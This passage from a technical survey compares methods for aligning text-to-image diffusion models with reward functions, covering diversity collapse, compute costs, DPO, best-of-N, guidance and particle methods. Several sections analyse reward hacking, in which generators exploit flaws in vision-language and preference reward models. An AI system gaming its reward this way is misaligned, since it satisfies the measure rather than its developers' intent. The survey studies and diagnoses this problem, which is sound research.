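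Comparing images for the same prompt is important because a model that produces one fixed picture for each prompt can still have a high average distance across all samples. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) reports the average distance both within prompts and across all samples.

Variety usually falls as the reward rises, so a fair comparison also needs models with similar rewards. The table, from *Distribution-Based Regularization*, compares versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each at its first checkpoint to reach about 95% on GenEval, using 64 images per prompt. RAM is a method that trains the generator on its own images, weighted by their advantages. DrawBench is a set of prompts unrelated to the training task.

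| Model | DreamSim diversity, GenEval prompts | DreamSim diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| RAM, KL weight 1 | 0.163 | 0.193 |
| RAM, KL weight 3 | 0.184 | 0.214 |
| RAM, KL weight 2, plus a variety reward | 0.218 | 0.233 |

Fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO removed about half of the base model's variety on GenEval prompts and almost a third on DrawBench prompts. Training used no reward for the DrawBench prompts, so the loss there can't be part of an intended tilt.

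A higher diversity score isn't always better. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) trained a face generator with DDPO to produce images that compress well. Its Vendi score on CLIP features rose from 10.3 to 13.0, which may only mean that it had started making images unlike the base model's. It is therefore sensible to compare a fine-tuned model's score with the base model's.

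### Distance from the base model and human judgement

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, use the divergence over the denoising path as an upper bound on the KL divergence between finished images. To estimate it, run the fine-tuned model with fresh noise, call both networks at every step, and average

D_path = E Σ_t ‖μ_θ(x_t, t) − μ_base(x_t, t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

over many images, where μ_θ and μ_base are the means the two models predict for the next sample.

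This number is hard to interpret alone, but together with the reward it limits how far the model q can be from the exact tilt. The penalised reward of q is α KL(q ‖ p*) below the optimum α log Z, so

KL(q ‖ p*) ≤ log Z − E_q[r]/α + D_path

The average of exp(r/α) over base images estimates Z. In the three-output example at α = 1, a model that always produces C has an average reward of 2, well above the exact tilt's 0.81. The right-hand side is at least 0.56 − 2 + 3.0, or about 1.6 nats, while for the exact tilt it can be zero. The check only suits mild tilts, because with strong ones a limited sample of base images usually underestimates log Z, which makes the model seem closer to the target than it is.

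*Distribution-Based Regularization* instead measures drift on finished images, using the Fréchet distance (the formula behind FID) between the sets of 64 images that each model generates for the same prompt. This avoids the noisy sampler, but with so few images the values are useful only for comparison with one another.

The last check is to have people compare outputs from the base and fine-tuned models for the same prompts, without knowing which model produced which. Some comparisons should show a grid of images from each model, since one image per model can't reveal repetition. If the fine-tuned model wins 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for its true win rate is roughly 50% to 70%. With 240 wins out of 400, the interval narrows to roughly 55% to 65%.

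### Telling an intended tilt from a collapse

Some loss of variety may be what the developer asked for. In the three-output example, the chance that two outputs differ rises from 45% for the base model to 64% with a mild tilt (α = 1), but falls to 16% with a strong one (α = 0.25).

An optimiser can also lose variety that the target distribution would keep. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that policy-gradient training computes the KL penalty only on images the current model generates. If watercolours have fallen to 0.1% of the outputs, a batch of 64 images has a 6% chance of containing one. In the other batches, training has no watercolour to reinforce, even if half the images in the exact tilted distribution would be watercolours.

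One can distinguish the two causes by running the training code on a problem with a known answer. Pachebat and colleagues give the formulas for a mixture of Gaussians with a quadratic reward. In the simplest case, every Gaussian has the same variance s² in all directions and the reward is linear, with r(x)/α = b · x. The exact tilt then leaves the variances unchanged, moves each mean μ_i to μ_i + s²b, and multiplies each Gaussian's weight by exp(b · μ_i) before rescaling the weights to sum to one.

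One test uses two equal bumps at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with s² = 0.5 and b = (0, 4). The exact tilt moves them to (−2, 2) and (2, 2) and leaves each with half the samples, so any real imbalance in the fine-tuned model comes from the training. With b = (0.5, 4) instead, the right-hand bump should get 88% of the samples, so that imbalance is correct, but a model that puts all its samples there has collapsed.

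An evaluation should report each bump's share, centre and width separately. Pachebat and colleagues conclude that their method recovers the target, but they list squared errors of 1.59 to 2.20 for the overall mean, compared with 0.004 for the base model on its own distribution. If these errors are averages over the two coordinates, an error of 2 could mean that every sample landed in one bump, or that neither bump moved up.

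A toy problem is useful for finding bugs and biases, such as the one from the starting noise, but is a poor guide to how a large network will behave. For a real generator with a mild tilt, the base model's own images can provide the reference. If half of them have the right number of apples, then 128 images contain about 64 correct ones, and the DreamSim diversity of those 64 estimates the diversity that would remain under perfect conditioning. For a graded reward, the diversity estimate weights each pair of images by exp((r(x_i) + r(x_j))/α). A fine-tuned model with much less variety than this reference has collapsed further than the tilt requires.

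### Failures on record

When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic score, the images first improved, then became nearly identical. Without a KL term, the optimum for each prompt is the single highest-scoring image, so a better optimiser would only have caused this collapse sooner. They also rewarded the model for producing images that compress badly. Too much of this training covered the images in fine texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms.

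In Barceló and colleagues' experiment with faces, DDPO raised the aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.55, while the Vendi score on CLIP features, which measures variety, fell from 10.3 to 4.6. To preserve the overall structure of the faces, they then trained only parts of the denoising path that come after the noisiest steps. With hand-picked steps, the Vendi score was 9.9, but the aesthetic score rose only to 5.18. Choosing the steps during training gave a Vendi score of 9.6 and an aesthetic score of 5.41, about two-thirds of DDPO's gain.

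DPO training generates no images, so the model can overfit without a reward score to show it. Testing on held-out preference pairs can reveal memorised choices, but it may miss the kind of collapse that Kang and colleagues saw, where the margin kept growing. The developer should therefore log the denoising error on the preferred images and also generate samples at regular intervals.

Vision-language rewards have other weaknesses besides the written numbers that fooled LLaVA. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer rewards on 202 pairs of images, where people had judged one image clean and the other to contain artefacts such as duplicated limbs. ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, scored the clean image higher in 39 and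 scored the flawed one higher in 14. UnifiedReward, another vision-language model, tied on 92 pairs and scored the clean image higher in 86. HPS, a conventional preference network, scored the clean image higher in 108, little better than chance.

They then trained Janus-Pro, an image generator with 7 billion parameters, on several rewards. GPT-4o graded the results:

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
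|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS + object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + artefact reward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training with HPS made the images prettier but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Training with ORM improved all three grades slightly, but the images still had distorted objects. During that training, the ORM score rose while the scores from preference and aesthetic networks fell. With a 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, both rewards improved all three grades, perhaps because a weaker generator has more real faults to correct. Janus-Pro generates images token by token instead of denoising them, so these results are better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion training.

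### Remedies

Raising the KL weight helps up to a point. In the GenEval experiment, raising it from 1 to 3 increased RAM's diversity from 0.163 to 0.184, still far below the base model's 0.302. At a weight of 4, the model no longer reached 95%. The KL weight made more difference for text rendering, where raising it from 2 to 5 increased diversity from 0.128 to 0.192, compared with 0.258 for the base model. Each weight needs its own training run, and the penalty limits changes to the denoising path, so it controls the variety of finished images only indirectly.

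Early stopping needs no extra runs, only saved checkpoints and a held-out measure to choose between them. Papers often use it for their baselines. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, for example, shows images from DDPO and DRaFT at the last checkpoint before significant collapse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* objects that early stopping does not address the causes of gaming. The reward still has the same errors, and the model may already have exploited some of them.

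Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the LoRA weights after training reduced overfitting more effectively than early stopping or a KL penalty. They tested this by training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as the held-out reward. With scaling, each layer uses W + cBA with c below 1, which moves the model smoothly back toward the base model. They chose c = 0.75 for their model with three rewards.

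LoRA scaling is convenient because one training run gives a range of strengths, but the evidence for it is limited. It comes from one old generator and two related rewards, and the KL penalty in the comparison covered only the last denoising step. The scaled model also has no definite α. Cheng and colleagues' method is more closely connected to the tilt. It mixes the denoising steps of the base and fine-tuned models in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, which approximates a temperature of α/λ. The approximation is exact for the shifted Gaussian, but the method runs two networks at every step.

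Combining rewards makes it harder to exploit any one reward's weaknesses. HPS with an object detector beat HPS alone on all three of GPT-4o's grades, but the images were still oversaturated and had artefacts, which neither reward reliably penalises. Adding rewards also doesn't restore variety if each one scores images separately. DiffusionNFT had slightly less variety with several rewards than with one, though the two models used different guidance settings.

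A better reward model can catch flaws that an earlier one is known to miss. Hong, Kao and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of the question automatically. The resulting reward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs but was wrong on 39. Adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661, but made aesthetics somewhat worse. A generator trained on this reward for long enough could still learn to exploit its errors.

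Another option is to reward variety directly. Clark and colleagues tried adding a reward for differences between images in the same batch, but the results were overly stylised, perhaps partly because their batches mixed different prompts. *Distribution-Based Regularization* compares images for the same prompt and gives each one a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the others. At 95% on GenEval, diversity was 0.218 with this bonus, compared with 0.184 for the best setting of the KL weight alone. Diversity also improved when measured with an image encoder that the bonus didn't use. The bonus added at most 3% to the time per training step.

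A variety bonus changes the target to a tilt by the original reward plus the bonus, so a developer who adds one has to choose its weight as well as α. Liu, Li and colleagues use a similar bonus and present a proof that it leaves the optimum unchanged. But over a whole denoising path, their bonus adds up to a reward for the variety of the finished images, which generally does change the optimum.

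## What each training route costs

Most of the computation in fine-tuning goes into running the generator network, so counting these runs is a simple way to compare the methods. A method whose updates each take more computation can still take less overall if it needs fewer of them. The count for a single training run leaves out the work of collecting human judgements and repeating the training for every new reward.

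### Network calls for one training image

The table gives compute figures for 40 sampling steps, with each image contributing to one update. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, and the DPO figure is half the compute for a pair.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes | Reward calls | Activations in memory | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | 40 | 1 | 42 | 1, with gradient | 1 call | prompts |
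| Full backpropagation | 80 | 40 | 160 | 1, with gradient | 1 call | prompts |
| Adjoint Matching | 100 | 60 | 180 | 1, with gradient | 1 call | prompts |
| Policy gradient | 80 | 40 | 160 | 1, value only | 1 call | prompts |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 2 | 1 | 4 | none | 2 calls | labelled pairs |
| DPO, fresh samples | 42 | 1 | 44 | 1, value only | 2 calls | prompts |

DRaFT-1 backpropagates through only one call to the model, so it doesn't need checkpointing. Full backpropagation needs it, and recomputing the activations accounts for 40 of its 80 forward passes.

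For Adjoint Matching, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues list 40 forward passes for sampling, 40 backward passes through the base model to carry the reward gradient back, and 20 more backward passes to train on half of the steps. Computing the activations for those 60 backward passes takes another 60 forward passes. The 40 backward passes through the base model don't compute weight gradients, so each counts as one forward pass instead of two.

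Policy-gradient training generates the image and then runs each of the 40 steps again with gradients. This takes as much compute as 160 forward passes, the same as full backpropagation. A KL penalty adds 40 forward passes of the base model. Flow-GRPO trains with 10 sampling steps, which cuts the total without the penalty from 160 to 40.

DPO on a fixed set of pairs needs four network evaluations per pair and no sampling. Both images' activations have to be in memory together because the loss depends on the difference between them. If the trainer generates new pairs instead, sampling accounts for 40 of the 44 forward passes per image.

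Some methods store the noisy latents along the path, which takes only about 1.3 MB per image at 16-bit precision. Adjoint Matching also stores a gradient vector at every step, which doubles the storage. It can process its 20 training terms in parallel to save time, but then it must hold the activations of up to 20 calls in memory.

Two common choices change these totals. Classifier-free guidance, which Clark and colleagues used in their DRaFT experiments, doubles the number of model calls during sampling. With LoRA, a backward pass takes little more compute than a forward pass, because the frozen weights need no gradients. This lowers the totals to about 120 for full backpropagation and policy gradients and about 160 for Adjoint Matching, but the total for DRaFT-1 only falls from 42 to 41.

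### A comparison at equal running time

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared most of these methods on a text-to-image flow-matching model that produces 512-pixel images. Each run used two 80 GB A100 GPUs, a batch of 40 images, and ImageReward as the reward. They ran every method three times, each with a different random set of 40,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts.

Each method ran for roughly the same time, between 33 and 48 hours, so methods with faster iterations completed more of them. The scores below are for sampling without fresh noise. The continuous adjoint is the version of Adjoint Matching that uses the full adjoint instead of the lean one.

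| Method | Seconds per iteration | Iterations | ImageReward (training reward) | HPSv2 (held out) | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | −0.92 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 29 | 6,000 | 0.71 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 35 | 4,000 | 1.25 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 99 | 1,500 | 0.42 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| DPO, fresh samples | 118 | 1,000 | −0.96 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| Adjoint Matching | 156 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 24.5 | 37.2 |
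| Continuous adjoint | 204 | 750 | −0.25 | 21.3 | 48.4 |

The pass counts predict some of these times better than others. Adjoint Matching should take 4.3 times as long per iteration as DRaFT-1, and it took 4.5 times as long. DRaFT-40, which is full backpropagation, should take 3.8 times as long but took only 2.8 times as long. DPO on fresh samples should take about as long as DRaFT-1 but took more than three times as long. Training each pair at many noise levels, or using 40 pairs per batch instead of 40 images, would explain much of that gap.

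DRaFT-1 scored clearly higher than Adjoint Matching on the reward it trained on. The two were level on HPSv2, which neither method trained on, since the difference of 0.1 is smaller than the standard errors. Adjoint Matching scored higher on two other held-out measures, PickScore (19.8 against 19.4) and CLIP score (31.7 against 31.0), and kept much more variety in its samples.

The variety result is less impressive than it looks, because DRaFT-1 had reached a higher training reward. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also report scores after about a quarter of the running time, which allow a fairer comparison. Among models that trained and sampled with memoryless noise, DRaFT-1 had an ImageReward of 0.91 and a diversity of 35.2 after 1,000 iterations, while Adjoint Matching had 0.88 and 34.5. So at a similar training reward, Adjoint Matching had no more variety than a DRaFT-1 run stopped early,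 and it took more than four times as long to reach that reward. Its HPSv2 score was higher, at 25.0 against 23.6.

Adjoint Matching does well on held-out quality, which is arguably what a developer wants, even after a short training run. After about 11 hours it scored 23.7 on HPSv2, with a diversity of 43.4. DRaFT-1 scored 23.6 after about 10 hours, with a diversity of only 35.2.

The comparison also depends on how the company later generates its images. With moderate classifier-free guidance, Adjoint Matching scored higher on HPSv2, 25.6 to 24.7. With only 10 sampling steps and no guidance, it scored lower, 23.2 to 24.5. A company that cuts sampling steps to save money could therefore lose some of the improvement it paid for in training.

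The lean adjoint accounts for much of Adjoint Matching's success. The discrete adjoint, which differentiates the penalised reward through the whole sampler, took 152 seconds per iteration, almost the same as Adjoint Matching, but the fine-tuned model's ImageReward was still −0.55 after 1,000 iterations.

These times include running a fast reward network. A large vision-language model may take longer to score an image than the generator takes for a denoising step, and then the number of reward calls matters more. In this comparison, DRaFT-1 scored 160,000 images and Adjoint Matching 40,000. If a differentiable reward were slow enough, Adjoint Matching would improve held-out scores faster than DRaFT-1.

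### Fresh pairs and curated pairs in DPO

DPO ended near the base model in this test, and slightly below it on several measures. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues conclude that DPO isn't competitive for training on a model's own samples when the base model isn't already good. Their conclusion doesn't settle how well DPO works on curated human pairs.

The DPO trainer drew both images of each pair from the current model and used ImageReward to compute how likely each was to win. The base model's average ImageReward score is −0.92, so many of these pairs probably contained two poor images. Curated pairs often include images better than the model's own, which gives training a better target. The run was also short, covering at most 40,000 pairs (1,000 batches of 40), less than a twentieth of Pick-a-Pic. DPO used the same learning rate as most of the other methods, and a rate that suits DRaFT-1 may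 not suit DPO.

Pairs drawn from the model's own outputs do solve the coverage problem, so the poor result is more likely due to a weak training signal than to a wrong target.

There is direct evidence that DPO on human pairs works better than this. In the tests in *CRAFT*, a March 2026 paper unrelated to the personalisation method of the same name, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's average ImageReward from 0.82 to 1.04 and its HPSv2.1 score from 27.9 to 29.8. But training took about 638 H100 GPU-hours, because the usual recipe processes a great many images, even though each one takes little compute.

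GPU hours from different papers are hard to compare. *CRAFT* gives 80.6 hours for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the InPO comparison gives 204.8, probably on slower hardware.

### Steady but biased, or unbiased but noisy

Pass counts also don't show how much the generator learns from each pass. DRaFT-style methods and policy gradients can use similar amounts of computation and get very different information from it. Reward Score Matching, which Lee and colleagues published in April 2026, puts most of these methods into one framework. (It doesn't cover Diffusion-DPO.) In this framework, every method trains the network's score towards

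∇ log p_t(x_t) + Ψ_t

where the first term is the base model's score and Ψ_t is an estimate of ∇V_t/α, the correction that produces the tilted distribution. The main difference between the methods is how they estimate it.

A method with access to the reward gradient can apply the reward network to the one-step guess of the clean image and use

Ψ_t ≈ (1/α) ∇r(x̂_0)

This estimate varies little from one sample to the next, but it is badly biased at noisy steps, where x̂_0 is blurred. Averaging over more samples doesn't remove the bias.

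A policy gradient needs only the value of the reward. With a memoryless sampler, its estimate from one image is

Ψ_t ≈ r(x_0) z / (α s_t)

where z is the fresh noise drawn at that step and s_t = √h σ(t) is the standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds. On average this gives the exact gradient of the expected reward. (The expected reward is close to the value function only for weak tilts.) But a single estimate is mostly noise, and its variance is proportional to 1/s_t². It is therefore least reliable at clean steps, where the sampler adds little fresh noise.

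For a flow-matching model with the memoryless schedule, σ(t)² is 18 at t = 0.9 and 0.22 at t = 0.1. If the reward varies by a similar amount at both times, the estimate at t = 0.1 has 81 times the variance, so a trainer would need 81 times as many samples there for the same precision.

With few samples, a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Lee and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where they could compute the right answer. Stopping the sampler partway and scoring a one-step guess at the final sample introduces some bias but removes a lot of noise, so it could be more accurate than running the sampler to the end. Subtracting the average reward also reduced the error, with no extra computation.

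Lee and colleagues looked for wasted computation in existing methods. TempFlow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for flow-matching models, generates six continuations from the same noisy image at every step and averages the results. It uses as much computation on clean steps as on noisy ones, but gives the updates from clean steps less weight and clips many of them. When Lee and colleagues trained on an aesthetic score, they moved more of the continuations to the clean steps and switched off a step that was still too noisy to be useful. The score rose faster for a comparable KL divergence.

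For GenEval they did the reverse and concentrated the continuations on noisy steps, which matter most for an image's content. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached a GenEval score of 0.97 at an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training cost. The estimate is rough because they read TempFlow-GRPO's progress off a published graph instead of running it again, so they also couldn't compare how far the two models had moved from the base model. DiffusionNFT had already reached 0.98 from the same base model, and this experiment doesn't show which of the two methods is cheaper.

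Using several continuations at every step of a 50-step diffusion sampler would take too much compute. Using many continuations at a few steps and none at the others worked better than using one at every step.

Some gradient-based methods train a small extra network alongside the generator to correct their bias. Lee and colleagues found that the learned corrections in two of these methods, VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB, were practically zero. A developer can leave out such a network to save computation.

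The GenEval result is the useful one for the company that wants three apples. The company's reward is a count, so it has to use a value-only method. Value-only estimates are most reliable at the noisy steps, which mostly determine the number of apples.

### Labels, reward models and tuning

DPO on fixed pairs needs the least computation per image, but people have to label which image in each pair they prefer. At ten seconds per pair, labelling Pick-a-Pic would take about 2,400 hours. A company that wants generally attractive images can use this public dataset for free. It would have to collect its own labels for a house style or an unusual product.

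The other methods use a reward model, which is usually also trained on human choices. The company can reuse this model to score whatever images a new generator produces. Fixed pairs are reusable too, but they become less informative as generators improve and stop making images like the ones in the dataset. For a requirement such as the number of apples, an existing object detector avoids most of the labelling, though someone still has to check its mistakes.

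Tuning α multiplies the compute needed for training. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues ran Adjoint Matching three times at each of three strengths. Each run took about 87 GPU hours, for a total of about 780. A company can skip the repeats, but it will rarely choose the right α on its first run.

Other settings can matter as much as α. When Domingo-Enrich and colleagues made α 12.5 times smaller, the diversity of Adjoint Matching fell from 40.9 to 34.5. It fell further, to 26.7, when they kept that α but raised the learning rate by half and slightly changed another optimiser setting. A sweep over α alone may therefore miss the setting with the larger effect, and an α that works for one learning rate may not work for another.

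Fine-tuning also fixes the reward and α in the model. If the company later wants slightly more realism and less colour, it has to train again. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers usually choose the weights of several rewards by grid search, and that the number of models needed to cover the possible weights grows exponentially with the number of rewards. With weights that sum to one and change in steps of 0.1, two rewards have 11 combinations, three have 66 and four have 286. At 87 GPU hours per run, covering three rewards would take about 5,700 GPU hours for a single value of α.

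Two methods avoid most of these runs. Cheng and colleagues train one model per reward and mix the models' denoising steps in proportions the user chooses. Three rewards then need only three training runs, but generating an image means running all three networks at each sampling step. Clark and colleagues add up the LoRA corrections from different rewards in the chosen proportions, which leaves the computation needed for sampling unchanged. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Cheng and colleagues found that mixing denoising steps gave a better trade-off between two rewards than averaging the models' weights. Both methods are approximate, so a company that will use one combination for a long time may still prefer to train for it directly.

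### Training on 100 images

*CRAFT* aims to reduce both the data and the computation. The name stands for Composite Reward Assisted Fine-Tuning, and the method trains a generator on a small selection of its own best images:

1. Take 10,000 prompts and have a language model write several more detailed versions of each.
2. Generate images from the original and the rewritten prompts with the base model.
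3. Score every image with HPSv2.1, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor, always against the original prompt. Keep a group only if a rewritten prompt led to an image that beats the original on all three scores.
4. Select the 100 images with the highest weighted score.
5. Run ordinary denoising training on these images, giving more weight to those that scored well within their group.

After training, SDXL averaged 32.7 on HPSv2.1, compared with 27.9 for the base model, 29.8 for Diffusion-DPO and 32.3 for SPO, a method that creates new preference pairs during sampling. On ImageReward, which wasn't part of the selection, the trained model scored 1.31, compared with 1.10 for SPO.

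The paper's main claim is that its fine-tuning is 11 to 220 times faster than earlier methods. This counts only the last step of the procedure, which took 4 hours of H100 time on SDXL. Generating and scoring the candidates took another 20.1 hours. The table gives the speed-ups with and without these two steps.

| Compared with | GPU hours on SDXL | Speed-up, training only | Speed-up, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
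| Diffusion-DPO | 638.1 | 160 times | 26 times |
| MaPO | 545.6 | 136 times | 23 times |
| SPO | 63.0 | 16 times | 2.6 times |

A saving of 26 times over Diffusion-DPO is still large. Against SPO, the strongest competitor on most of the scores, the saving is modest.

The figure of 100 images also excludes the large amount of human judgement data used to train all three scoring networks. A developer using this method avoids collecting new preferences only if existing reward models already measure what the developer wants.

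Ordinary training on the same 100 images, without the extra weighting, gave about 70% of the gain in HPSv2.1 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, so much of the improvement comes from simple imitation. Choosing the best images seems to matter less than the method's description suggests. In a separate test, 500 random images from the filtered set scored 33.1 and the top 100 scored 33.2, although the top 100 needed only 200 updates instead of 500.

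Training for 200 updates with a batch size of 128 uses each of the 100 images about 256 times. This repetition is a good reason to check for lost variety, but the paper doesn't report how much images for the same prompt differ. The method has no α and doesn't target the exponential tilt, so the developer controls its strength through image selection and training length.

The company with the apples has another reason to be cautious. On GenEval's counting task, SDXL's score fell from 42.8% to 36.9% after this training, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 45.6%. Part of the drop may be chance, but none of the three scores used to select the images measures object counts, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. It would be easy to replace one of them with an object detector, because the method needs only the reward's value.

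## Shifting the output without retraining the generator

Inference-time methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and instead use extra computation for every output. The simplest need no training, and the user can change the reward or α from one request to the next.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N draws N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs only the reward's value, not its gradient, so the reward can come from an object counter. Generating all N images at once takes less time but more GPU memory, as *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes.

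If no two images tie, the kept image has the density

q_N(x) = N F(r(x))^(N−1) p_base(x)

where F(r(x)) is again the share of base images that score lower than x. This extends the tilt for the better of two outputs, with (N − 1) log F(r(x)) in place of r(x)/α. It differs from the exponential tilt however large N is.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this bound with similar ones for other divergences. The bound is 1.84 nats for N = 16 and only 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws per image. The divergence is lower when outputs tie on reward. In the example with three outputs, best-of-16 returns output C 56% of the time, at a divergence of 1.58 nats.

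If a generator outputs standard normal numbers and the reward is the number itself, the best of 16 samples averages 1.77. This is only slightly below the 1.92 average of the exponential tilt with the same divergence from the original distribution. Best-of-16 outputs are less varied, though, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 compared with 1 for the tilt.

To target a particular α, one can pick one of the N draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/α). The selected draw's distribution approaches the exact tilted distribution as N grows, but only mild tilts are practical, as in reward-weighted regression. For example, reweighting samples from N(0, 1) toward N(2, 1) leaves about one effective sample in 55, and reweighting them toward N(3, 1) leaves about one in 8,100.

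The company that wants three apples has an easier case, because its reward is yes or no. If the base model gets the count right 20% of the time, a batch of 16 images contains at least one correct image 97% of the time. Sampling until an image is correct takes five draws on average and samples exactly from the base distribution conditioned on the right count. At a success rate of 1%, best-of-16 succeeds only 15% of the time, and sampling until success takes 100 draws on average.

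### Guidance with the reward gradient

Guidance uses the reward during sampling instead of waiting for the finished image. Sampling from the tilted distribution requires adding ∇V_t/α to the score, where V_t is the value function. For a flow-matching model, this amounts to replacing the estimate x̂_0 of the clean image with

x̂_0 + [t²/(1 − t)] ∇V_t(x_t)/α

Since V_t is intractable, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) uses the reward of x̂_0 in its place. At every step, it

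1. calls the network on the noisy sample x_t and computes x̂_0,
2. decodes x̂_0 and scores it with the reward network,
3. backpropagates the score to x_t, through the reward network, the decoder and the generator,
4. adds a multiple of this gradient to the next noisy sample.

In practice, developers rarely take that multiple from the formula. *GLASS Flows* (2025), for example, recommends tuning the guidance strength.

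Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, shows where the error in DPS comes from. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[r(x_0) | x_t] = [(1 − t)/t²] Cov(x_0, r(x_0) | x_t)

and DPS computes the same covariance with the reward replaced by a straight-line approximation around x̂_0. That is accurate near the end of sampling, when few clean images could lie behind x_t, but can be badly wrong at high noise.

Even in one dimension, the error concentrates samples around the highest-reward output far more than the tilt requires. With a standard normal base distribution, the reward −x²/2 and α = 0.25, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.20. With exact scores and tiny steps, DPS gives a variance of 0.125 if the sampler adds DDPM-type noise and only 0.018 if it adds none.

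Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, find the same crowding when guidance estimates the value from a finite number of samples. They also show that such guidance cannot select high-reward modes, which are separate peaks of a distribution. Each sample moves toward the best point of its own mode, and too few end up in the mode with the higher reward. They suggest weakening the reward on a schedule to prevent the crowding and using best-of-N to choose between modes. Together, the two methods often come close to the exact tilt.

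### Putting the gradient into the noise

Guidance also moves noisy samples to places that the generator rarely saw in training. Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, try to avoid this by leaving the predicted mean μ_θ alone and changing the fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t [√ρ w + √(1 − ρ) z]

Here z is an ordinary Gaussian draw, w is the reward gradient whitened to have the statistics of Gaussian noise, and ρ sets the strength.

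The methods were compared on FLUX, counting calls to the generator. For each column in the table, the reward is the score reported in that column. SVDD draws several candidates for the next noisy sample and keeps the one whose x̂_0 scores highest.

| Method | Generator calls per output | Aesthetic score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 25 | 6.03 | 20.5 |
| Best-of-20 | 500 | 6.73 | 21.5 |
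| DPS, best of 20 | 500 | 6.76 | 21.5 |
| SVDD | 500 | 7.14 | 22.0 |
| NoiseTilt | 25 | 7.45 | 22.2 |
| NoiseTilt, best of 20 | 500 | 7.97 | 23.3 |

The headline claim is that NoiseTilt with 25 calls beats every other method with 500, a twentyfold saving, but this count leaves out backward passes. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so including them halves the saving, even before adding the decoder and reward network. The whitening also takes 13% to 19% of the total time on two FLUX.2 models, according to *RadAG* (2026). SVDD avoids backward passes, but with five candidates per step on a four-step generator, *RadAG* counts 19 generator calls, 21 decodings and 20 reward calls per image.

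NoiseTilt has no proof that its outputs follow the tilted distribution, and ρ does not correspond to any fixed α. Its video result on Wan2.1 is also a little suspicious, because VideoReward rose sharply from −0.40 to 3.47 while held-out measures hardly changed (aesthetic quality went from 0.610 to 0.612). The videos may have improved in ways the held-out measures don't capture, or the gain may come from reward gaming.

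### Particle methods

Particle methods run several partial samples, called particles, side by side. At chosen steps they copy promising particles and drop others. Feynman-Kac (FK) steering is a common version:

1. Start K particles from independent noise.
2. Move each one from time t to the next time s with the base sampler.
3. Give each a weight of exp((V̂_s − V̂_t)/α), where V̂ is an estimate of the value, often the reward of x̂_0.
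4. Draw K particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights, and continue.

Multiplying the weights along a path cancels the intermediate estimates. If V̂ is the same for every particle at the start and equals the reward at the end, the product is exp(r(x_0)/α) times a constant. FK steering therefore converges to the exact tilted distribution as K grows, even when the intermediate estimates are poor, which makes it safer in theory than guidance.

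With few particles, the main problem is collapse. Even when the weights are equal, drawing four particles with replacement keeps only 2.7 different ones on average, and copies diverge only if the sampler adds fresh noise. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* reports that FK steering with four particles and best-of-4 both reached an HPSv2 score of 0.308 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, compared with 0.293 for the base model.

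Because the stitched value network takes noisy samples directly as input, the sampler can try several next steps per particle and keep the best. This raised the score from 0.283 to 0.303 on the Medium model, but only to 0.310 on the Large one. On FLUX, eight particles with six tries each matched 14 ordinary particles while using 33% less computation. However, always keeping the best try means the weights no longer cancel, so the guarantee no longer applies.

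In *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) find the particle whose x̂_0 has the highest reward at each guided step and pull the others toward it, instead of copying particles. This needs no extra generator calls. They prove that one estimate of the ideal guidance becomes this pull as α goes to zero, so the method aims at the reward maximum. The table gives averages over four images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward. LiDAR is an earlier method that steers with a batch of quickly generated preview images.

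| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Seconds for four images |
|---|---|---|---|
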